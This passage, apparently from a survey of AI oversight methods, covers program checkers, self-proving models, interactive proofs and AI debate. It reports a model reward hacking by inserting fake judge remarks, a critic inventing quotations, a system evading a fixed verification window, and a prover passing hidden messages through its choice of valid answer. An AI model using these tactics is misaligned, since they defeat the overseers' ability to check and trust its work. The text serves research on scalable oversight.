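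Agarwal's definitions allow such a verifier, since they give it the system as input and measure its running time by the length of θ. But the proof of the statistical barrier covers only the verifier's questions. The proof is correct when the overseer can only ask questions and the system might do anything on the inputs left out, as in the 2ⁿ argument.

According to the paper's numerical bound, any sound verifier with n questions wrongly rejects all the aligned classifiers in some interval of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. The bound is also restricted to verifiers that choose all their questions in advance, because the proof places the limit on θ in the middle of the widest gap between those questions. Overseers normally know the limit before they ask anything. Even one who doesn't could ask about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten such questions locate θ to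 within 1/1,024, whereas the bound would leave an interval of at least 1/22.

The trilemma still holds for neural networks and for systems that can run any program, because the computational argument alone implies it (for networks, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP). But the claim that the two barriers are independent is wrong. Agarwal argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, but a verifier could then quickly settle the NP-hard questions about networks by reading their weights, without asking the network anything.

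Agarwal's own experiment shows that reading a network's weights can verify infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal trained a small network, with 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A form of interval analysis then certified this property for regions covering up to 49% of the square, without querying the network on any individual input. For regions covering 64% or more, the analysis returned "inconclusive", a third verdict that the paper's definition of a verifier doesn't include. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma. However, the network had reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property on the whole square.

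### Evading a window fixed in advance

Gumbau Mezquita proves a related theorem, called universal evadability, about systems that modify themselves. At each stage, a verifier checks the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, called its window, and must approve the system if its behaviour on all of them is correct. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that it approves at every stage even though each one is unsafe. In the proof, each system behaves correctly on the inputs in the current window and incorrectly on all others.

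This construction needs a rule that fixes every window in advance, so that the system's program can contain the rule. If the overseer instead waits until the system is finished and then draws inputs at random from a range much larger than the window, almost any question would expose the system. To go undetected when questions are random, a system must misbehave only rarely, as with the one bad input among 2ⁿ.

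The theorem also doesn't cover verifiers that read code. The three checks of the licence program's invariant finish quickly and cover every possible sequence of requests, although Gumbau Mezquita argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited fragment of behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover a verifier that returns "don't know" after seeing only correct behaviour either, because it assumes that such evidence leads to approval. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses verifiers that withhold approval, arguing that they are useless or reject safe systems. But withholding approval may be the right decision, because the paper's own construction shows that a system can behave correctly in the window without being safe.

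### Checking the answer instead of the program

A user who asks a system one question only needs to know whether that answer is right, not how the system behaves on every input. Blum and Kannan (1989) turned this idea into a theory of program checkers in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*.

Suppose that a program P, which should compute a function f, has returned the answer P(x) on input x. A program checker for f is a randomised procedure that receives x and P(x), may run P on other inputs, and meets two conditions:

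- If P is correct on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker almost certainly rejects, whatever P does on other inputs.

If P(x) is right but P has bugs elsewhere, the definition allows either verdict. The checker should also take less time than computing f does. Otherwise it could just be a second program for f, perhaps with the same bug.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker gives no verdict on P as a whole. Nobody has to find the one bad input among 2ⁿ in advance either. If a user sends that input, the checker rejects the answer. The user then knows that something went wrong, but needs some other way to get an answer.

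### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check of this kind for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program is asked to multiply two matrices A and B and returns C. To test whether AB = C, the verifier fills a column r with zeros and ones, tossing a fair coin for each entry. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If the two columns differ, C is wrong.

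Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of C should be 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

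Half of the choices expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong product of any size. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The possible choices of r can be grouped into pairs that differ only in position j. Within a pair, the i-th entries of the two results Dr differ by that non-zero number, so they can't both be zero. At least one member of every pair therefore exposes the error.

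A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes k independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 1,048,576 after 20 rounds. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*), so the number of multiplications grows with the square of the matrix size. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing AB by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take at most six billion.

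The probability comes entirely from the verifier's own coin tosses, so the guarantee holds for every pair of matrices, even if someone designed the program to deceive. But the program must commit to C before the verifier picks r. A program given r = (1, 0) in advance could put any values in the second column of C and still pass the check.

### Getting the right answer from a faulty program

For some functions, a verifier can recover the right answer as well as detect a wrong one. Suppose that P should multiply numbers by a secret constant a and return the remainder on division by a fixed number m. It is right on 99% of inputs, but we don't know which. To find the answer for x, we pick a random number r from 0 to m − 1, ask P about r and about x + r (reduced to the same range), and subtract the first answer from the second. If both answers are right, the result is

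$$a(x+r) - ar = ax \pmod m.$$

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random number, so P answers each one wrongly with probability at most 1%. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time, even if P always fails on x itself. Repeating the procedure three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in 800.

This technique, called self-correction, defeats a trap on a single input because neither of the two random questions is likely to be the trap. But it assumes that P's answer to one question doesn't depend on the others, which may not hold for an AI system with a memory. The function must also have a structure that lets the verifier recover the answer it wants from the answers to two random questions, and nobody knows how to do this for legal opinions.

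### Training a model to prove its answers

Checks like these let an overseer use a model that is only usually right, provided that the model supplies what the check requires. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a model to supply it. The model first gives an answer y to an input x, then responds to questions from a verifier, an ordinary algorithm that people have written and analysed. If y is wrong, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, however the model responds and however powerful it is. A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts with probability at least β.

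The limit s holds for every input, while β is an average, much like the coverage of an abstaining verifier. Poor training lowers β, leaving more of the model's answers unproved, but it can't raise s.

Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model that claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 also has to supply two whole numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that

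$$1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53.$$

Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 53 and can't be larger than 53. If the model claimed 51, the first check would fail, since 51 doesn't divide 212. If it claimed 1, which divides both, no pair of coefficients could work, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. In this example the verifier asks no questions and s is zero.

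They trained small language models from scratch, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate examples that contain the input, the right answer and a valid proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it came after the first. A third version added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the divisor and the coefficients, to the training examples. On 1,000 new pairs, the models scored as follows:

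| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove their answers lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. Even the best model failed to prove 4% of its answers, and about two thirds of those were right, so a user who relied on the verifier would reject some correct answers. The training run with verifier feedback took over a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with intermediate steps. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than any training example showed, so they had learned more than how to copy those steps.

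The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply proofs, but Euclid's algorithm already finds greatest common divisors quickly and without error, so no one needs a language model for this. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task, and they say a natural next step is a single model that can satisfy many verifiers.

Training proofs can be hard to obtain for harder tasks. Amit and colleagues suggest sometimes working backwards to produce them. For example, it is easier to prove that a large number p is prime if you know the prime factors of p − 1, but these can be very hard to find. Instead, you can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. They warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to how the examples were generated instead of the general skill.

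The conference version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), appeared after training against automatic checks had become common. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use on full-sized language models, as an implementation of their verifier-feedback method. This training has spread from mathematics to areas such as medical reasoning and robotics, but it uses the check only to supply the reward. The trained model can still answer a new question wrongly, and a user gets the guarantee for that answer only by running a sound check on it.

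### Which tasks have such a check

Many tasks are easier to check than to do, provided that the system supplies the right evidence:

| Task | What the system supplies | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | The sorted list | Checks the order, and that the items are the same |
| Factor a number | Its prime factors | Tests that they are prime and multiplies them |
| Satisfy a set of logical constraints | A value for each variable | Tests each constraint |
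| Prove a theorem | A formal proof | Runs a proof checker |

For some yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers is easy to check. A single assignment of values that satisfies a set of constraints proves that they have a solution, but a proof that they have none can be enormously long. Similarly, anyone can check that a delivery route visits every town and add up its length, but there is no known short, general way to check that no shorter route exists. A verifier can check many more such claims by questioning a powerful prover over several rounds.

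There is no algorithm for checking proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, so developers often have a language model grade them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured how accurately models check proofs, using a simple formal language so that a conventional program could determine the right verdict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a high average accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular new proof.

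Asking the grader again doesn't provide one either. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) took up to seven verdicts on each proof from the same model. The more verdicts it took, the less often they all agreed, as expected of any partly random grader. A majority vote can remove random errors, but a model that misjudges a step may well do so every time. In Freivalds' test, by contrast, each new round has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product, however many rounds the product has already passed.

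Much of what people ask of AI systems has no exact specification to check against. There is no formal definition of a fair summary or sound medical advice, and it may take years to find out whether a business plan works. An overseer can still check parts of such answers, such as whether the sources a summary cites exist and contain the quoted words.

Even a perfect check doesn't control which of several right answers the system gives. The coefficients 4 and −5 prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 just as well as 1 and −1 do, and there are infinitely many other valid pairs. A dishonest system could use its choice of pair to pass a hidden message to another system. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only the pair with the smallest positive first coefficient, but it has no rule that simple for a task like writing a program, where countless texts are correct.

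## Interactive proofs and debate

Some sets of logical constraints have no solution, but nobody knows a short proof of this. A powerful prover can still convince a verifier that no solution exists by answering questions the verifier picks at random, an exchange called an interactive proof. As in Freivalds' test, the prover has to commit to each answer before learning how the verifier will check it.

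### Questions instead of a written proof

The verifier in an interactive proof has little computing time but can toss coins. The prover can have unlimited computing power, and the verifier doesn't trust it. They exchange messages about a claim, and then the verifier accepts or rejects it. The protocol has to be complete and sound in the following sense:

- Complete: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
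- Sound: if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3, whatever it sends.

By repeating the exchange and going with the majority, the verifier can make both errors as rare as it likes, though not impossible.

*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a classic example of an interactive proof. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one network, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so any prover is right only half the time. Each further round halves a lying prover's chance of going undetected.

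### The sum-check protocol

A much more general method is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. With it, a prover can convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of the inputs 0 and 1. Take

$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2+2x_1+1,$$

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder on division by 101. The values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the sum is 9. Anyone can add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be far too many to add. In the protocol, the verifier evaluates g only once:

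1. The prover claims that the sum is 9. In support, it leaves the first input open, adds up over the second, and sends the result, g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 5x + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and checks that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and gets 5 × 10 + 2 = 52. The prover now has to show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 52.
3. The prover sends g(10,x) = 10x + 21. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 21 and 31, add up to 52.
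4. The verifier draws another random number, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 10 × 7 + 21 = 91. The verifier works out g(10,7) = 70 + 20 + 1 = 91 for itself, and since the two agree, it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 10. It can't send 5x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so it sends another polynomial, such as 6x + 2, whose values 2 and 8 add up to 10. The verifier draws 10 and gets 62. But g(10,0) + g(10,1) is 52, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It might send 20x + 21, since 21 + 41 = 62. The verifier draws 7 and gets 161, which is 60 modulo 101. It then computes g(10,7), gets 91, and rejects.

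The verifier misses the lie only if one of the draws hits a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. The verifier accepts only polynomials of the form ax + b, and two different polynomials of this form agree at no more than one of the 101 points. The verifier therefore misses the lie with probability at most 1/101 in each round and 2/101 overall. For n variables, each raised to at most the power d, and a prime p in place of 101, the bound is nd/p. With 100 variables, d = 1 and a prime near 2⁶¹, the bound is below one in 10¹⁶.

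To use this for logical constraints, we translate each one into a polynomial that is 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it doesn't. For example, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of all these polynomials is 1 exactly when every constraint holds, so its sum counts the solutions. A prover who claims that there are none claims that the sum is 0. (The prime has to be larger than 2ⁿ, so that no other count leaves the remainder 0.)

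The same method can establish that none of a system's 2ⁿ possible inputs is bad. An overseer who only asks the system questions would have to try every input to establish this. But this method requires a formula for the system's behaviour, because the last step evaluates g at (10,7), and the system accepts only zeros and ones.

### What a time-limited verifier can learn from a powerful prover

Within weeks of the method's discovery, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols,

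$$\mathsf{IP}=\mathsf{PSPACE}.$$

IP is the set of problems that have interactive proofs in which the verifier's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. PSPACE is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with that length.

One such problem is whether a program with m bits of memory and no outside input ever opens the safe. The program may run for as many as 2ᵐ steps before it does, and no known method lets a verifier working alone always get the right answer much faster than by running the program. With a prover's help, the verifier can confirm either answer, "it opens the safe at some point" or "it never does", in time that grows only polynomially with m and the length of the program.

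The prover still has to do the computing. A program with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ configurations, too many for any physical machine to go through. Researchers have therefore looked for doubly efficient proofs, in which the prover needs little more time than the original computation took and the verifier needs much less. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that related cryptographic protocols, which are secure only against cheating provers with limited computing power, are already in wide use.

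### Why interaction cannot settle undecidable questions

Suppose we can calculate the verifier's time limit, t steps, from the length of the claim. The verifier can then toss at most t coins and read at most t symbols from the prover, so there are only finitely many ways for a prover to behave. For each of them, we can go through every result of the coin tosses and calculate how often the verifier accepts. The highest of these probabilities is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. This calculation may take very long, but it always ends and decides the claim without a prover. If claims of the form "this program never opens the safe" had such an interactive proof, the calculation would decide safety for all programs, which is impossible.

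The calculation covers every possible prover, including one that knew whether each program halts. So for any given protocol, some programs are safe, but even an infinitely intelligent prover that knew they were safe could not convince the verifier.

Dropping the time limit helps only with semi-decidable claims. We can calculate the best chance of acceptance within one step, then within two, and so on. This chance eventually rises above 1/3 if and only if the claim is true, so anyone with enough time can confirm every true claim alone. Since the claim that a program never does X is not semi-decidable, no such protocol works for every safe program.

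### Provers who share entangled particles

A verifier can check more by questioning two provers separately, as detectives question suspects, than by questioning one. Suppose that two provers claim they can divide a large club into two teams so that at least 90% of all pairs of rivals end up on opposite teams. The verifier picks a random pair of rivals and asks each prover about one of the two, chosen at random. The provers must name the same team if they are asked about the same person, and different teams otherwise. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. Ji and colleagues show that if every member has the same number of rivals and every division separates at most 60% of the pairs, no provers pass more than 90% of the time. The verifier hears only two answers, however large the club is.

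Two provers like these can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any claim that has a proof checkable in exponential time. But the provers can behave in only finitely many ways, so undecidability still limits what the verifier can decide.

It disappears if the provers share entangled particles. Entanglement is a quantum effect that makes the results of measurements on separate particles more closely related than any prior agreement could. In one simple game, the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each replies with a bit. The provers win if their replies differ when both received a 1, and match otherwise. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time, but with it they can reach about 85%, even though they still can't send each other messages.

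Entangled provers can share systems of any size, so there is no longer a finite list of strategies to go through. We can search through larger and larger systems, but we never know whether an even larger one would do better. Ji and colleagues proved that this makes an enormous difference:

$$\mathsf{MIP}^*=\mathsf{RE}.$$

MIP* is the set of problems that an efficient verifier can settle by questioning entangled provers, and RE is the set of semi-decidable problems. For every program, there is a game that two entangled provers can win every time if the program halts, but at most half the time if it runs forever. The verifier's effort depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long it runs.

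The proof starts with a simple game that the provers can always win if the program halts within n steps. A compression procedure turns the game for 2ⁿ steps into one that takes the verifier about as much work as the game for n steps. Repeating the procedure would cover 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, and so on. Ji and colleagues cover all running times at once with a game that refers to its own compressed version, much as the program D used its own text.

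So entangled provers could convince an efficient verifier that a program will eventually open the safe. A verifier could also confirm this by running the program, but that might take far too long. The provers, though, would need an entangled system that grows with the program's running time.

A newer counterpart to this result covers claims that a program never does something, which are more interesting for safety. Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco=coRE* that, with a different kind of entanglement, the provers can convince an efficient verifier of any true claim of a type whose false cases are semi-decidable, such as "This program never opens the safe." If the program does open the safe at some point, the provers convince the verifier less than half the time.

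In the usual description of entanglement, each prover holds one part of a shared system and measures only that part. Lin uses the commuting-operator model, in which both provers measure the same system and the only restriction is that the order of their measurements must not affect the results. The two descriptions are equivalent for finite systems, but an infinite system can allow strategies that no finite system can approximate.

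Lin's provers need such infinite systems. If a finite system were always enough to win more than half the time, a search through all finite systems would eventually confirm every safe program, and safety would be semi-decidable. Nobody knows whether such infinite systems are physically possible. An experiment could in principle test this with a game that only commuting-operator provers can win, but the known example has about 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, and Lin considers it impractical. AI systems run on ordinary computers and share no entanglement, so the ceiling applies to them.

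### Two AI systems debate before a judge

Overseers of AI usually face a different obstacle, because they want to know things that no formula defines, such as whether a contract is fair or a plan is sensible. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes to solve this by training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward. OpenAI explained that if the full reasoning is too long to show a person, the debaters can narrow their disagreement until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly.

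*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about code might go. One system writes a long change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version is different. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

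If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. The reason is the same as in a board game, where it can be extremely hard to work out from the opening position who would win, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won after two perfect players play it out.

Single-prover proofs cover the same problems as debate, but a second debater helps when the verifier relies on human judgement. The sum-check verifier evaluated g at (10,7), although the inputs originally stood for yes and no. A formula has a value there, but nobody can say what a lawyer's verdict on a contract would be if the answer to some yes-or-no question about it were 10. Debaters ask the judge only ordinary questions. Theorists model the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone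 can consult an oracle. Debate's result relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not, as Chen and colleagues explain.

### How little the judge has to read

In a technique called cross-examination, the judge checks at most one step of a computation. One debater, Alice, carries out the whole computation and writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong, which the judge then checks. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so an honest Bob has a wrong step to point to. If all her steps are right, the judge will find nothing wrong with the step he chooses.

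Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits the judge has to read. For a computation of m elementary steps, Bob's pointer takes log₂ m bits, and the disputed step takes three more, one for its result and two for its inputs. A computation of about a million steps requires 23 bits, and one of about a billion requires 33. They also prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

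The debaters don't save any work this way, since Alice has to write out the whole computation and Bob has to check it. The 2018 theorem assumed they had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols for debaters with realistic limits. The honest debater needs little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large the problem is. To check a long contract, a person might read only a few sentences. The three researchers also extended the protocols to judges whose answers vary at random, and proved the main theorem for that case in Lean.

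In exchange, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For the software change, the author would have to document every part of the code fully enough to answer in advance any criticism the reviewer could make.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The debaters could avoid writing everything out by working recursively. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one of them, Alice splits that one, and so on. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can let a dishonest Alice win such debates and which had turned up in actual trials.

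Suppose that x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims x is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't. Alice now divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, and much internet encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. So he has to guess, and if he guesses wrong, he will be disputing a true statement.

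In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how probable each one is, not find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns rewards to the extent that she is right about his errors, and in the last round human judgement replaces his estimate.

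If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. She gains almost nothing, because she would have to know something about the subclaims that Bob doesn't to prove him badly wrong.

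This makes things harder for an honest Alice, whose argument Bob can attack by giving low probabilities to many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that she can win only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$$\text{each subclaim is wrong with probability} \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the conclusion is wrong with probability} \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

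For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is "most studies find that it works". A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn this conclusion, so ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can, in the worst case, add up to certain failure.

Stability matters only for completeness. A dishonest Alice can't win on average even with an unstable argument, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting good arguments, like a sound verifier that abstains. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, for example, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only about one millionth. Bob's estimates must be precise enough for such a small reward to count, which multiplies the theorem's upper bound on his computation by about a trillion.

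The main theorem originally contained an error, which a July 2026 revision fixed by changing the definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the corrected condition further.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to play this game, using questions about long texts. Neither player learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, but say their results don't refute the theory. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their debates were too short to contain the obfuscated arguments that the protocol was designed to handle.

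### Going back to a single prover

Debate requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions are realistic, and ask whether a single prover could convince a verifier that consults a human only a few times.

A verifier who checks only a few human judgements can't settle arbitrary questions, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. If the answer depends on all of a million judgements, such a verifier will miss a single false one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the answer stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong. To change the answer, a prover must then falsify more than that share, which random checks are likely to expose.

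If some questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could report a correct answer to a question that should never have come up. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover commit at the start to a checksum of all its questions and answers.

This assumption resembles the stability condition of prover-estimator debate. Both methods work for conclusions that rest on plenty of evidence, but not for those that a single judgement could overturn. One disastrous clause can overturn the conclusion that a contract is safe, so someone still has to read the whole contract or write out the full argument for a doubly efficient debate.

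### When the judge makes mistakes

The bound of 2/101 in the sum-check example holds against every prover because it follows from a fact about polynomials. No comparable fact limits how often people err. In the theory of debate, the oracle's answers are correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes, and the debaters influence which questions the judges get.

Suppose that a computation has a million correct steps, and that the judge would wrongly reject a thousand of them. A random spot check would hit one of those steps 0.1% of the time. In cross-examination, Bob chooses the step, so if he knows the judge's weaknesses, he can pick one that the judge would wrongly reject and defeat Alice every time, even though she made no mistakes. Asking the judge again helps only if the judge's errors are random, which is the case that the 2023 protocols cover.

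A debate before a fallible judge therefore has no guaranteed limit on how often the wrong side wins. Irving and colleagues noted that the method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true depends on the debaters, the judge and the subject, and can be determined only by experiment.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate once the debaters had trained to win. It found no such improvement with consultancy, in which a system argues for an answer without an opponent.

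The strongest training experiment so far is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), which trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution.

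Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. It inserted fake remarks from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

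Debate raised peak accuracy on new problems only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without this limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained for debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. The instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only for defeating them, and by the end it rarely conceded. In early experiments, letting the judge declare a draw did no better than having no critic.

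In another test, they weakened the judge by limiting it to short answers and preventing it from reasoning first. The critic then began inventing quotations and bluffing. Letting the solution's author reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. When the researchers instead told the author to give wrong answers, training it for the judge's approval taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned bad aims may behave differently from one following a bad instruction.

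### When a critic helps the judge

Kenton and colleagues worked with problems that have one right answer, where a weak judge can partly check the critic's objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what a critic adds in such cases, without training. A strong model proposed and defended an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one of the two conditions, a second copy of the strong model also agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. The gains below are in percentage points of a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

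| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judge mainly stopped approving wrong answers.

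Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a clear gain. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference, so a single criticism may be enough when the debaters aren't training against the judge.

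### People as judges

The largest recent study with human judges suggests that debate helps people too, though less than the theory might suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, one true and one false. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

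Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, the share didn't change significantly (from 51.3% to 48.8%). Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered. The evidence for this is very weak, since the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

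Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The AI judges knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to learn from debate and more room to be misled by it.

If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should cancel out some of the mistakes. Weighted voting worked best for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges helped significantly, even with more judges. Discussion could also do harm. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The effect was reversed in panels of dissimilar judges.

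## Restricting what the verifier will examine

Debate needs a judge who is usually right, and interactive proofs need a prover with a lot of computing power. An overseer who has neither can still refuse to examine most programs, as the eBPF verifier does when it rejects programs it can't show will terminate.

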